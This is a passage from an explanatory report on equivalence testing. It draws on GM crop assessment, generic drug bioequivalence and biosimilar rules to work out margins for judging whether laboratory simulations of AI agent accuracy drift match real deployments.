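The group is the GM crop, the counterpart or the references, and a block is a part of one field. The variety term describes how each reference variety differs from the average reference. Its variance, *V*, plays the same role as τ². The equivalence limits are then

reference mean ± *t* × √(*V* + SE²)

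where SE is the standard error of the difference between the GM crop and the reference mean. This is nearly the same formula as the prediction interval for a new deployment, except that SE also includes the GM crop's own measurement error. As with τ², including *V* keeps the limits from closing in on the average as the trial grows.

The trial gives only estimates of the mean and *V*, so the limits are uncertain. Van der Voet and colleagues considered ignoring this uncertainty (point limits) or narrowing the range to allow for it (inner limits), but chose to widen the range (outer limits). In the invented drift data from eight firms, point limits would run from 0.8 to 13.2 points, and inner limits from about 3.6 to 10.4. Outer limits in the strictest sense would be a tolerance interval, from about −6.4 to 20.4, but Van der Voet and colleagues' formula widens the range only as far as a prediction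 interval does, to about −1.4 to 15.4.

Their reason was that ordinary varieties probably differ by less than safety would allow. Limits based on natural variation are therefore stricter than true safety limits, and widening them a little should do no harm. This argument is reasonable for crops but doesn't apply to drift, because nobody has shown that users could tolerate errors larger than the differences between deployments. So an experimenter has no similar reason to prefer outer limits.

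### Four possible verdicts

EFSA's method has four possible outcomes, compared with two for an ordinary equivalence test. The table illustrates these four with invented laboratory results, each with a standard error of 1 point, and limits of −1.4 to 15.4.

| Category | Condition | Laboratory mean and 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Equivalence | The whole interval is inside the limits | 9 (7.4 to 10.6) |
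| II. Equivalence more likely than not | The mean is inside, but the interval crosses a limit | 14.5 (12.9 to 16.1) |
| III. Non-equivalence more likely than not | The mean is outside, but the interval crosses a limit | 16 (14.4 to 17.6) |
| IV. Non-equivalence | The whole interval is outside the limits | 18 (16.4 to 19.6) |

Van der Voet and colleagues added the middle categories because field measurements are noisy and a strict test would often fail good crops. Only category I puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence. They explain that the line between categories II and III is a difference test that allows for variation between varieties. Treating category II as a pass therefore repeats the old mistake of reading a non-significant difference as equivalence.

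The simulated trials had eight sites, four blocks per site and six reference varieties. When the GM crop was drawn at random from the same distribution as the references, it reached category I in only 76–77% of runs, though its mean was inside the limits in 95%. A crop exactly at the theoretical limit, 27.2% above the reference average, reached category I in about 5% of runs, as intended.

That 5% applies when the limits are known. Van der Voet and colleagues acknowledge that the strict test's properties can be defined only for given limits. If the trial had to estimate the limits from six varieties, a crop at the theoretical limit would reach category I about a third of the time, because the test treats estimated limits as fixed.

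### A trial of GM maize

They also applied the method to real data on a GM maize, its counterpart and 13 reference varieties, grown at four sites in one year. After they dropped constituents that were mostly too scarce to measure, 53 remained:

- 44 were in category I;
- 5 were in category II;
- 2, niacin and palmitic acid, were in category III;
- 2, ash and phytic acid, had no proper verdict because the estimated variance between varieties was zero.

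The GM maize differed significantly from its counterpart in 23 constituents, and 20 of these were in category I. Using natural variation was helpful because it showed that most of the differences were small compared with those between ordinary varieties. Van der Voet and colleagues estimated that two varieties picked at random would differ significantly in about 36 constituents.

The two category III results had different explanations. Niacin in the GM maize was 24% below the reference average and 13% below the level in its counterpart, so the modification may have lowered it. Palmitic acid was above the reference range in both the GM maize and its counterpart, which suggests that the high level came from an unusual original variety rather than the modification.

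The trial also had a weakness that any study of deployments would share. Ten of the 13 reference varieties grew at only one site, so if one of them had a high niacin level, there was no way to tell from the data whether it would have been high everywhere or only in that field.

### The industry's objections

In *Comments on the paper "A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences"*, Ward, Nemeth and colleagues (2012) called the method "fundamentally flawed". All six were statisticians or scientists who worked for or represented companies that sell agricultural products: Syngenta, Monsanto, BASF, Pioneer, Dow AgroSciences and Bayer. These companies had an interest in easier approval, but readers can check the arguments without trusting the motives behind them.

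#### Limits that depend on the chosen varieties

Ward and colleagues objected that two nearly identical GM crops could get different verdicts because their makers had planted different reference varieties. They proposed common limits based on historical data or on new studies done for that purpose.

In a reply published with the critique, van der Voet and colleagues said that results always vary by chance when someone repeats an experiment, and that this is no objection if the studies are rigorous. They argued that existing historical databases could not separate differences between varieties from differences between growing conditions. They also corrected a misprint in two of their formulas, which had named the counterpart instead of the references.

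Their answer is less convincing for small trials. With six reference varieties and the variances from their own simulation, the upper limit would be below about +20% in one trial in ten and above about +54% in another one in ten. A crop 30% above the average could therefore pass easily in one small trial and fail in another. With 20 varieties, the corresponding limits would be about +21% and +34%.

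#### Varieties that respond differently to different sites

The more technical objection was about site-by-variety interaction, where the difference between two varieties changes from place to place. For example, one maize variety might contain more protein than another in a wet field but less in a dry one. The original model has no term for this interaction, so it treats it as random error in individual plots.

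Ward and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials under each of several conditions to see how this affected the difference test. When a GM crop and its counterpart were truly the same on average, the test was supposed to find a difference 10% of the time. It found one 29% of the time when the interaction variance was half the variance between varieties, and 36% of the time when the two variances were equal. They based the interaction variances on their companies' unpublished data on maize, soybean and canola.

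The error is a form of pseudoreplication. In a trial with eight sites and four plots per site, each crop has 32 plots. But the four plots at one site share whatever is peculiar to that crop at that site, so the trial gives only eight independent readings of the interaction. The model treats all 32 plots as independent, which makes the standard error too small.

These figures describe the difference test, not the equivalence test. Ward and colleagues said the effect on the equivalence test was much less obvious, because someone must first decide whether the limits should include the interaction. Van der Voet and colleagues agreed that interactions matter, noting that they had found significant ones for 8 of the 53 maize constituents, but disagreed that EFSA should wait for a complete solution before using the method.

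A drift experimenter could make the same error. Suppose an experiment has 20 runs, five in each of four simulated workplaces. Results vary between workplaces with a standard deviation of 2 points, and between runs in the same workplace by another 2. The true standard error of the mean is about 1.1 points, but an experimenter who treated all 20 runs as independent would calculate about 0.6.

Even with a better model, someone has to decide what to do about an interaction once it is found. In a 2019 workshop talk, *Safety assessment of GMOs*, van der Voet imagined a GM crop with a value of 100 at one site and 10 everywhere else, while all the other varieties had 10 at every site. Van der Voet thought the officials who manage risks should decide whether to call the crop equivalent at some sites and not at others. A company whose simulated agent matched real drift in every type of business except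 one would face a similar choice.

#### The influence of the original variety

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2021), four Bayer employees, objected in *Comparative Analysis of Genetically-Modified Crops* that the equivalence test mostly measures the variety that received the new gene. If that variety is unusual, the GM crop can fail even when the modification has no effect, as may have happened with palmitic acid. A harmful modification could also pass if it cancelled out a peculiarity of the original variety.

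One group of researchers proposed judging only the effect of the genetic modification, with a margin of 1.69 times the standard deviation between varieties. They also noted that EFSA's limits loosen when fewer reference varieties are planted, which encourages companies to plant fewer.

### Would an ordinary variety pass?

In *EFSA Genetically Engineered Crop Composition Equivalence Approach*, Herman, Huang and colleagues (2019) checked the method on a crop that should pass, applying it to the same conventional variety in four separate studies. The method failed to establish equivalence for 19.7%, 22.9%, 25.4% and 53.5% of the constituents, and the result for a given constituent often changed from study to study. Rod Herman, the lead author, had also signed the 2012 critique and was affiliated with Dow AgroSciences at the time.

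The first three figures were to be expected, because in van der Voet and colleagues' simulation, a crop from the same population as the references missed category I in 23–24% of runs. The 53.5% is far higher, which may mean either that something was unusual about that study or that small trials can give badly wrong results. Constituents of the same plant are also related to one another, so one unlucky set of reference varieties can affect many verdicts.

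Herman and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the method's value. The results do show that a single failure means little, but some of these constituents may have been in category II.

Drift researchers could borrow this check by treating each real deployment in turn as if it were the laboratory experiment, calculating the margin from the others, and counting how many pass. If many real deployments fail, a laboratory experiment's failure is weak evidence that the experiment is unrealistic. The check doesn't measure how often a useless experiment would pass, so researchers would still need a zero-drift control.

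### Attempts to repair the test

Statisticians have since tried to estimate the limits and run the test in one step. Kang and Vahl (2016) developed two such procedures. One uses generalised pivotal quantities, a way of simulating plausible values for all the unknown means and variances together.

Vahl and Kang also proposed comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Leday, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate equivalence testing for food safety assessment*, give the measure as

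(*d*² + ω² + 2σ²) / (2ω² + 2σ²)

where *d* is the difference between the new crop and the reference mean, ω² is the variance between references, and σ² is the variance of a single measurement. The top line is the expected squared difference between a measurement of the new crop and one of a reference. The bottom line is the same quantity for two different references. A ratio well above 1 means that the new crop differs from the references more than they differ from one another.

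In the invented drift data, ω² is 10 and σ² is 4. A laboratory result 2 points from the field mean has a ratio of 0.79, and a result of zero drift, which is 7 points from the mean, has a ratio of 2.39. If each measurement had a standard error of 6 points instead of 2, the ratio for zero drift would fall to 1.42, because noise makes all the differences look more alike.

The measure still needs a limit. Engel and van der Voet (2021), in *Equivalence tests for safety assessment of genetically modified crops using plant composition data*, choose it by deciding how often a good crop should pass. Leday and colleagues describe the steps:

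1. Simulate a trial in which the new crop is just another reference variety.
2. Calculate the highest plausible value of the ratio, taken as its upper 95% confidence limit.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the equivalence limit so that 95% of these values fall below it.

This largely solves the problem that Herman and colleagues found, because ordinary varieties now pass about 95% of the time by design. But the limit now depends on the quality of the data. A trial with few references gives less certain ratios, so the limit has to rise, and more unusual crops will pass as well. Applied to drift, the method would protect a good laboratory from failing by chance, but an experimenter who measured fewer deployments would still get a looser limit.

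Leday and colleagues reanalysed the GM maize with this approach. They found equivalence for 47 of the 53 constituents, equivalence more likely than not for 5, and no equivalence for 1, so even ash and phytic acid could be classified. Jiang and colleagues suggested a simpler solution, switching to a fixed margin of 25% of the average for constituents that barely vary between references.

Leday and colleagues also tested whether their method could reject anything. They extended it to assess 456 substances in potatoes together and compared nine breeding clones, which contained many genes from wild relatives, with 40 ordinary varieties. None of the clones passed, though two were more likely equivalent than not. When they treated each ordinary variety in turn as the new crop, 36 of the 40 passed. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the clones were very different from ordinary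 potatoes.

#### Scaled differences and historical references

In *Equivalence limit scaled differences for untargeted safety assessments*, van der Voet, Goedhart and colleagues (2019) divide each difference by its equivalence limit, so a result between −1 and +1 is inside the limits whatever its original units. For drift, this would let an experimenter plot accuracy, tone and tool use on one chart, but a scaled result of 0.5 might be a small error on one measure and a large one on another.

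The limits can come from outside sources or from earlier data. Feeding studies on rats can't include enough reference diets to estimate natural variation, so van der Voet and colleagues used results from past studies. In one comparison of GM maize with ordinary feed, 35 measures of the rats' health were equivalent and another 5 were more likely equivalent than not.

Drift researchers will rarely have many deployments at once, so historical data would also help them, as long as the past deployments used the same model and test.

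### A decade of use

EU rules now require at least six reference varieties and eight trial sites. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023) reviewed EFSA's opinions from 2017 to 2021, in which companies used 6 to 24 reference varieties. GM crops often differed significantly from their counterparts, but far fewer constituents fell into categories III and IV. Of 236 comparisons for one maize, DAS-40278-9, 80 showed a significant difference from the counterpart, 24 fell into category III or IV, and 20 met both conditions.

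EFSA's experts look further into a constituent if it differs significantly from the counterpart and either falls in category III or IV or has no equivalence limits. Category II therefore counts as a pass in practice, even though it doesn't establish equivalence. For the constituents they look into, the experts consider whether the change could be toxic, cause allergies or affect nutrition, and they often conclude that it raises no concern. The equivalence test thus helps them decide where to look, which is a more modest use than proving that a laboratory experiment matches reality.

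Kleter and colleagues propose dropping the counterpart and the difference test, because comparison with the references already identifies nearly everything that needs attention. This would save money, but we cannot tell from the record they reviewed how well that comparison detects a harmful crop. We would expect few failures whether the crops were harmless or the limits were too generous.

EFSA still uses the original approach. *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313 × MON 89788* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, October 2026) is an opinion by EFSA's GMO panel on a soybean that tolerates several herbicides. Bayer had grown the soybean at eight sites in the United States with 11 reference varieties. The panel applied the same two tests and four categories to 65 constituents, first for plants sprayed with the intended herbicides and then for plants not sprayed with them. Both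 times, 60 constituents were in category I or II and none in III or IV.

The other five had no verdict because the reference varieties varied too little, as with ash and phytic acid in 2011. Two of them, methionine and lectins, also differed significantly from the counterpart. In the plants not treated with the intended herbicides, lectins measured 2.55 milligrams per gram, compared with 2.03 in the counterpart. The panel judged this increase harmless because processing greatly reduces lectin activity and because it had seen similar increases before without finding a toxic effect. Since the natural variation was too small to set a margin, the panel had to consider the consequences directly. A drift experimenter would likewise need a margin based on consequences when deployments hardly differ on some measure and the laboratory result differs slightly from theirs.

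## How have medicines regulators kept such margins from growing too wide?

For some generic drugs, medicines regulators widen the equivalence margin when blood levels of the original drug vary a lot, but they limit how much this variation can loosen the test. An experimenter could set similar limits so that wide differences between deployments don't allow almost any laboratory result to pass.

### Why the usual limits require large trials

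A company that wants to sell a generic usually has to show that the generic delivers about as much of the drug as the original, and about as quickly. Volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and researchers measure the drug's peak concentration in their blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%.

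This interval is wider when the same person's blood levels of a drug change a lot from one dose to the next. Researchers express that change as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, and call a drug highly variable if its within-person CV is 30% or more. About 20% of the generics that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed from 2003 to 2005 were highly variable, according to *Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach for Highly Variable Generic Drug* (Davit, Chen and colleagues, 2012).

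They also calculated how many volunteers a simple trial needs for an 80% chance of passing. If the true ratio is 105%, the trial needs 12 people at a CV of 15%, 38 at 30% and 132 at 60%. If the true ratio is 110%, it needs 236 at a CV of 60%. The Austrian consultancy BEBAC gives 382 for a CV of 60%, a true ratio of 90% and a 90% chance of passing. A highly variable original medicine might fail to pass as equivalent to itself in a trial of modest size.

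Large trials expose more healthy people to a drug and can discourage companies from developing generics, but avoiding these problems wouldn't by itself make wider limits safe. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, gives the FDA's medical argument that patients must be able to tolerate a wide range of drug levels, because the original drug proved safe and effective in clinical trials even though its levels varied widely within each patient.

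In this case, variation is itself evidence about consequences, which it isn't for drift.

### How the limits widen

To measure within-person variation, researchers give each volunteer the original at least twice. They work with logarithms, so that a ratio of two averages becomes a difference. The FDA's criterion for a highly variable drug is

(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ² ≤ (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

where μ_T and μ_R are the average log levels of the generic and the original, and σ is the original's within-person standard deviation on the log scale. The scaling constant, 0.25, determines how quickly the limits widen. Taking square roots shows that the ratio of the averages may range from exp(−0.893σ) to exp(0.893σ).

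The FDA applies this criterion only if *s*, the trial's estimate of σ, is at least 0.294, which corresponds to a CV of 30%. Below that cutoff, the usual limits of 80% and 125% apply. The European formula has the same cutoff but widens the limits more slowly as *s* increases. Its limits are exp(−0.760*s*) and exp(0.760*s*).

| Within-person CV | FDA's implied limits | European limits |
|---|---|---|
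| 30% | 80.0–125.0% | 80.0–125.0% |
| 40% | 70.9–141.0% | 74.6–134.0% |
| 50% | 65.6–152.4% | 69.8–143.2% |
| 60% | 61.0–164.0% | 69.8–143.2% |

The FDA calculates a 95% upper bound for (μ_T − μ_R)² − (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²σ² and requires that bound to be zero or less. Its limits are only implied because it does not compare a confidence interval with them. Like the one-step test for drift, this method allows for uncertainty in the difference and in σ together. European regulators calculate the limits from *s* and then treat them as fixed.

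Scaling makes a trial much more likely to pass. Suppose 36 volunteers each take the original twice and the generic once, the CV is 60%, and the two products are identical. The trial has about a 22% chance of passing under the usual limits, but over 90% under the FDA's scaled rule.

### Two restrictions on wide limits

Both the FDA and European regulators also require the estimated average ratio of generic to original to lie between 80% and 125%. Without this limit, a generic for a drug with a CV of 60% could deliver 50% more than the original on average and still pass the FDA's scaled test in a large enough trial, because the test's margin widens with variability.

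European regulators also cap the limits, which stop widening at a CV of 50% and so never go beyond 69.84% and 143.19%. Without the cap, the limits would keep widening for an extremely variable drug, or in a trial that happened to overestimate the variation. The FDA has no such cap and relies on the central-value constraint.

In *Bioequivalence and safety assessment of sorafenib tosylate tablets in healthy Chinese subjects*, a trial of a generic cancer drug, the 90% interval for peak concentration ran from 75.9% to 99.0%, so the generic would have failed under the usual limits. The original's CV was 42%, and the generic passed the scaled test. But the estimated ratio for one measure of total exposure was 81.7%. If it had been below 80%, the generic would have failed the constraint no matter how variable the original was.

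The central-value constraint is weaker than it looks because it applies to an estimate and ignores the uncertainty around it. Endrenyi and Tothfalusi (2009) point out in *Regulatory Conditions for the Determination of Bioequivalence of Highly Variable Drugs* that a generic with a true ratio of exactly 125%, which delivers 25% too much, meets the constraint half the time. In their simulations at a CV of 60% with the FDA's constants, the constraint decided almost every outcome, so such a generic could pass in nearly half of trials.

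Endrenyi and Tothfalusi consider the constraint hard to justify scientifically. Davit and colleagues defend it partly because it should give doctors and patients more confidence, and they report the argument that scaling alone can be far too permissive. They also acknowledge that once the CV exceeds 50% to 60%, the constraint determines the result instead of scaling. A constraint that determines the result so often needs its own justification, and for drift the obvious one is how large an average error users can tolerate.

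The FDA also uses scaling to tighten the limits for drugs such as warfarin, where small changes in blood level can be dangerous. It replaces 1.25 with 1.11 and 0.25 with 0.10, so the implied limits are 90% to 111% when σ is 0.10. Generics of these drugs must also pass the usual 80–125% test, which stops high variability from widening the limits beyond that range. The same variation therefore leads to very different margins, depending on the harm an error could cause.

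### False acceptances near the cutoff

Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger (2022), in *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence*, simulated a million trials under each of many conditions to find out how often products that should fail would pass. The worst results came when the true CV was 30%, right at the cutoff, and the true ratio was 125%. With 24 to 48 volunteers, the false-acceptance rates were:

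| Rule | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Usual fixed limits | 5.0% |
| European | 8.0–8.2% |
| FDA, judged by its implied limits | 13.4–17.1% |
| Gulf states (75–133% for any CV above 30%) | 14.9–23.2% |

This happens because the margin is estimated, as in the drift example. With 24 volunteers, the estimated CV of a drug whose true CV is 30% can easily fall anywhere from 23% to 43%. When the estimate is too high, the limits widen and a product that isn't equivalent is more likely to pass.

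Larger trials raise the error rate under the FDA and Gulf rules. When the true CV is 30%, the estimated CV is above the cutoff about half the time, whatever the size of the trial. The limits then jump, to at least 77–130% under the FDA's rule, and a larger trial is more likely to pass a product with a true ratio of 125%. European limits widen gradually from 80–125%, so the error rate hardly changes with trial size.

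The FDA argues that Schütz and colleagues count too many acceptances as mistakes. In the agency's model, limits based on the true σ start to widen at 0.25 instead of 0.294, so a product with a ratio of 125% and a CV of 30% is inside the true limits and should pass. The highest false-acceptance rate under this model is only 6.0% to 6.6%. Schütz and colleagues reply that the FDA does not approve products according to this model. More simulations can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about which products should fail.

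Schütz and colleagues object more broadly that "each study sets its own rules". In 500 simulated trials of a drug with a true CV of 35%, the lower European limit ranged from 71% to 80%, when it should have been about 77%. Doctors and patients cannot tell which limit a particular generic had to meet. Schütz and colleagues would pool variability estimates from many past trials and publish fixed, wider limits for each drug. Drift researchers could similarly calculate a margin from past deployments and publish it before anyone runs the laboratory experiment, so that noise in the new experiment could not widen the margin.

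A single unusual result can also inflate the variation, as the firm with a 14-point fall did in the invented data. Most regulators that use the European approach require companies to show that outliers did not cause the high variability, but there is no agreed method for doing so. Schütz suggested box plots as a joke at a symposium, and the suggestion ended up in the published questions and answers.

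#### The unfinished international guideline

Because these rules differ, the same trial could pass in one country and fail in another. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for medicines regulators, plans to address highly variable drugs in a guideline called M13C. *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* (Zhang, Tampal and Raines, 2025) reported in September 2025 that work had begun that February, that experts were still drafting the technical document, and that a public draft was expected around June 2027.

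The second guideline in the series, ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), took about 17 months to go from public draft to adoption in August 2026. At that pace, M13C would not be final until late 2028.

### Differences between batches

All these rules are based on how much one person's blood levels vary between doses of the same drug, not on how much products differ. The nearest equivalent in a drift study is how much one agent's score fluctuates, which is measurement noise and not part of τ. The rules for highly variable drugs are therefore a precedent for restricting a margin, but not for basing one on differences between deployments.

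Biosimilars are a closer match. They are near-copies of medicines made in living cells, so even the original varies from one batch, or lot, to the next. In September 2017 the FDA published draft guidance on comparing a biosimilar with its original in laboratory tests. For the most critical properties, it set the equivalence margin for the difference in averages at 1.5 times the standard deviation across the original's lots.

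Brennan (2017), in *Evaluating Analytical Similarity*, reported that Pfizer called the choice of margin arbitrary and said the draft did not address how to find a clinically meaningful one. Pfizer also warned that the manufacturer of the original medicine might change it while a competitor was still developing the copy. Drift researchers face the same risk whenever a developer updates the model that real deployments use.

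The FDA (2018) withdrew the draft that June. It said comments had raised issues affecting the cost and efficiency of development, including the statistical methods and the number of batches of the original medicine that companies would have to test. The draft's replacement still uses margins based on variation, so the withdrawal does not show that the agency had rejected them.

The agency issued a new draft in 2019 and finalized it in September 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA finalizes guidance on therapeutic protein biosimilars*). The final version, FDA's *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025), recommends testing at least 10 lots of the original and 6 to 10 of the biosimilar. One option is to calculate a "quality range", which is the original's mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and check that enough of the biosimilar's lots, such as 90%, fall inside it.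 The multiple is generally 3, though high-risk properties may need a smaller one. Companies can still propose an equivalence test instead.

A quality range can be more lenient than the old draft's margin of 1.5 standard deviations. If both products vary equally, a biosimilar whose average is 1.7 standard deviations from the original's would still have about 90% of its lots inside the range. Under the old draft, with 10 lots of each product, the observed averages could differ by only about 0.7 standard deviations, because the whole confidence interval had to fit within the margin.

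The FDA partly makes up for this by telling manufacturers to aim for the centre of the original's distribution. If most of a biosimilar's lots fall to one side of that centre, the agency may ask for a justification. It also advises against tolerance intervals, because they typically need about 30 lots to be meaningful, and against including expired lots, because they could exaggerate the original's variation.

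For the invented drift data, a range of three standard deviations would run from an improvement of 4.2 points to a fall of 18.2. The zero-drift control would lie well inside that range, so an experimenter who used the quality range would also need a rule about the centre.

### Applying a cap to drift

Suppose a company decides it can tolerate an error of up to 5 points in a forecast of average drift. The experimenter can then set the margin at 1.96τ or 5 points, whichever is smaller. In the invented data from eight firms, 1.96τ is 6.2 points, so the margin is ±5 points around the field mean of 7.

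The laboratory result of 9 differs from that mean by 2 points. The laboratory result's standard error is 1 and the field mean's is 1.32, so the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1.32²), or 1.66. With the usual multiplier of 1.645, the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 and the experiment passes. A *t*-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 1.895, which raises the upper limit to 5.1, and the experiment narrowly fails.

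The second calculation is cautious because it treats the laboratory's error as if it also came from only eight measurements. A common compromise, the Welch–Satterthwaite approximation, gives an upper limit of about 4.9.

The zero-drift control is 7 points below the field mean, so it fails under any of these methods. An experimenter could instead imitate the central-value constraint by keeping the prediction interval as the pass mark and also requiring the laboratory's mean to be within 5 points of the field mean. The next table shows how often each rule would pass the control and an experiment that truly reproduces the field average, if experimenters repeated the invented study with eight new firms each time. Both laboratory means have a standard error of 0.5 points, and the capped test uses the multiplier of 1.645 with a margin of ±5.

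| Rule | Control passes, τ = 3.16 | Control passes, τ = 5 | Good experiment passes, τ = 3.16 | Good experiment passes, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval alone | About 50% | About 85% | About 97% | About 99% |
| Prediction interval and central-value constraint | About 6% | About 15% | About 97% | About 98% |
| Whole 90% interval within ±5 | Under 1% | About 1% | About 93% | About 62% |

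The central-value constraint rejects most useless experiments and hardly any good ones, but it still passes the control more than 5% of the time. The capped test reliably rejects the control, but when firms differ widely, it also rejects more than a third of good experiments, because eight firms are too few to estimate the average precisely enough.

More field data can make the capped test less likely to fail a good experiment. With 20 firms and a τ of 5, the test would pass a good experiment about 97% of the time and the control less than 1% of the time. The cap therefore gives a laboratory with a good method a reason to measure more deployments.

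The cap also changes what the margin is based on. Once τ exceeds about 2.6 points, 1.96τ is larger than 5, so the cap alone sets the margin. The differences between firms then affect only how precisely the experimenter knows the field mean. The experimenter has to justify the 5 points by the consequences of a wrong forecast, which is the judgement a variation-based margin was supposed to avoid.

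## Which deployments should count as the reference?

An experiment's reference population is the set of deployments it is meant to represent. A cap limits the margin however much deployments differ. An experimenter can also narrow the margin by comparing the laboratory run only with deployments that resemble it, such as those with the same base model and the same amount of human review.

### When deployments are exchangeable

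A prediction interval applies only to a new deployment from the same population as the measured ones. *Meta-analysis prediction intervals are under reported in sport and exercise medicine* (Borg, Impellizzeri and colleagues, 2024) points out that using the interval to predict results in practice assumes practice resembles the studies, which may be false if, for example, the studies excluded certain patients.

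The random-effects model assumes exchangeability, meaning that the experimenter has no advance reason to expect more drift at one firm than at another. This assumption fails if the experimenter knows that some firms have human reviewers and expects review to reduce drift. The firms may still be what Higgins and colleagues call partially exchangeable, meaning that once the model accounts for review, the experimenter has no other advance reason to expect more drift at one firm than at another.

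Higgins and colleagues also argue that the studies need not be a random sample, because exchangeability is a judgement of similarity. This helps drift research, since nobody can draw a random sample of private deployments. But the judgement has to cover the new deployment too. Eight firms that volunteered may be exchangeable with one another and still differ from firms that would never volunteer.

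### What mixing deployments does to τ

If a share *p* of deployments belongs to a group whose average drift differs from the others' by *d*, pooling the two groups adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to τ². Suppose half the firms use a base model whose accuracy falls by 4 points on average, and half use one whose accuracy falls by 10. The difference is 6 points, so pooling adds 0.25 × 6² = 9. If τ² is 4 among firms with the same model, it is 13 among all the firms, and the margin of 1.96τ grows from 3.9 to 7.1 points.

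| Difference between deployments | Effect on τ |
|---|---|
| Base models, memory designs, tasks or users | Too high for any one type if the pool mixes types that drift differently; too low for a general claim if the pool contains only one type |
| Model updates midway | Higher if firms update at different times; unchanged or lower if all update together |
| Human review | Higher if only some firms have it; lower if firms add reviewers when their agents deteriorate |
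| Methods of measuring drift | Higher if firms use different tests or judges |

A simultaneous update can lower τ if it removes accumulated differences between firms. τ can also fall when firms bring in reviewers after a bad month, because the reviewers pull the worst agents back towards the average. Review is then partly a result of drift, so an experimenter who wants to use it as an explanation should record how much review each firm had at the start.

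Differences in how firms measure drift can inflate τ² even when their agents do not differ. Higgins and colleagues separate measurement bias from real differences by writing each study's result as a true effect plus a bias. If the biases are unrelated to the true effects, the two variances add up. Suppose 4 of the invented τ² of 10 comes from firms using different judges. The real differences then have a variance of 6, and the margin should be 4.8 points instead of 6.2. No one can tell from the drift figures alone how much of τ² comes from bias, so it is better for every firm to use the same test and judge.

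### Deployments that nobody hears about

Researchers may learn about a deployment only because someone noticed an incident, or because a company was happy to share its results. The next table shows how such selection would affect the accepted range in an invented population where accuracy falls by 7 points on average and τ is 3.16. The range is the mean ± 1.96τ, assuming an unlimited number of deployments.

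| Firms in the data | Mean fall (points) | τ (points) | Accepted range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 to 13.2 |
| Only falls above 10 (incidents) | 11.7 | 1.4 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| Only falls below 4 (good news) | 2.3 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 5.1 |
| Only falls below 4 or above 10 | 7.0 | 4.9 | −2.6 to 16.6 |

Selecting deployments from only one end of the range makes τ too small and shifts the mean. A laboratory that exactly reproduced the true average of 7 would then fail the equivalence test, whether the reference was the incident data or the good news. A zero-drift control would pass if the reference was the good news. Selecting from both ends makes τ too large.

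*Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world* (Hönekopp and Linden, 2022) found a similar pattern in simulated meta-analyses of psychology experiments under 1,440 sets of conditions. When journals favoured results in the expected direction, the estimate of τ was more often too low than too high. When journals favoured significant results in either direction, the estimate tended to be too high, especially if the true average effect was zero. Most of these errors were small or moderate, partly because the simulated journals still published some non-significant results. Errors in the average effect were much larger. In a drift experiment, such errors would put the margin in the wrong place even if its width were about right.

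Firms can also drop out. Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers gives the example of a depression trial in which patients who relapse are less likely to attend the final interview. Similarly, a firm that shuts down its agent in week 6 because it has deteriorated will have no result for week 12. The remaining agents will drift less on average and will usually differ less from one another. An experimenter can reduce this problem by recruiting firms when they install their agents and reporting the last measurement from each firm that leaves.

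### Explaining differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression extends the random-effects model by letting the expected drift depend on measured characteristics. With one characteristic, human review, the model is

observed drift in deployment *i* = β₀ + β₁ × reviewᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where reviewᵢ is 1 if the firm has regular review and 0 if it does not. The deployment effect, *u*ᵢ, now covers only the differences that review does not explain, and its variance is the residual τ².

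In the invented data, suppose that staff regularly check the agent's work at the four firms with falls of 2, 4, 5 and 6 points, and that nobody does at the four with falls of 7, 8, 10 and 14. Review could plausibly reduce drift, because a reviewer can correct a mistake before the agent stores it in memory. The calculation has three steps:

1. The reviewed firms have a mean fall of 4.25 points and the others 9.75, so β₀ is 9.75 and β₁ is −5.5.
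2. The squared distances from each firm's own group mean add up to 37.5, compared with 98 around the overall mean. Dividing by 6, the number of firms minus the two estimated means, gives 6.25.
3. Subtracting the measurement variance of 4 leaves a residual τ² of 2.25, so the residual τ is 1.5 points instead of 3.16.

Each group mean has a standard error of √(6.25/4), or 1.25 points. *Meta-regression in Stata* (Harbord and Higgins, 2008) calculates the prediction interval from a *t*-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus the number of coefficients, minus one. Here that gives 5 degrees of freedom, so the half-width is 2.571 × √(2.25 + 1.25²), or 5.0 points.

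| Reference population | Prediction interval (points) | Laboratory result of 9 (7.4 to 10.6) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight firms | −1.4 to 15.4 | Passes |
| Firms without review | 4.7 to 14.8 | Passes |
| Firms with review | −0.8 to 9.3 | Fails |

The interval for unreviewed firms excludes zero drift, so the zero-drift control clearly fails. The interval for reviewed firms includes zero, but the control from the earlier example, whose 90% interval extends 0.82 points either side of zero, would still fail by less than 0.1 points. A slightly more precise control would pass.

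The half-width of 5.0 also depends on the assumption that reviewed and unreviewed firms vary equally around their own averages. The four unreviewed firms are more spread out. If the experimenter used only their data, τ would be 2.4 and the prediction interval would run from −2.4 to 21.9, which again includes zero drift. Part of the improvement therefore comes from including the reviewed firms, which vary less, in the estimate of τ.

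### How easily a split can mislead

In this example, every reviewed firm drifted less than every unreviewed one. Whether that is good evidence depends on when the experimenter decided to compare reviewed and unreviewed firms.

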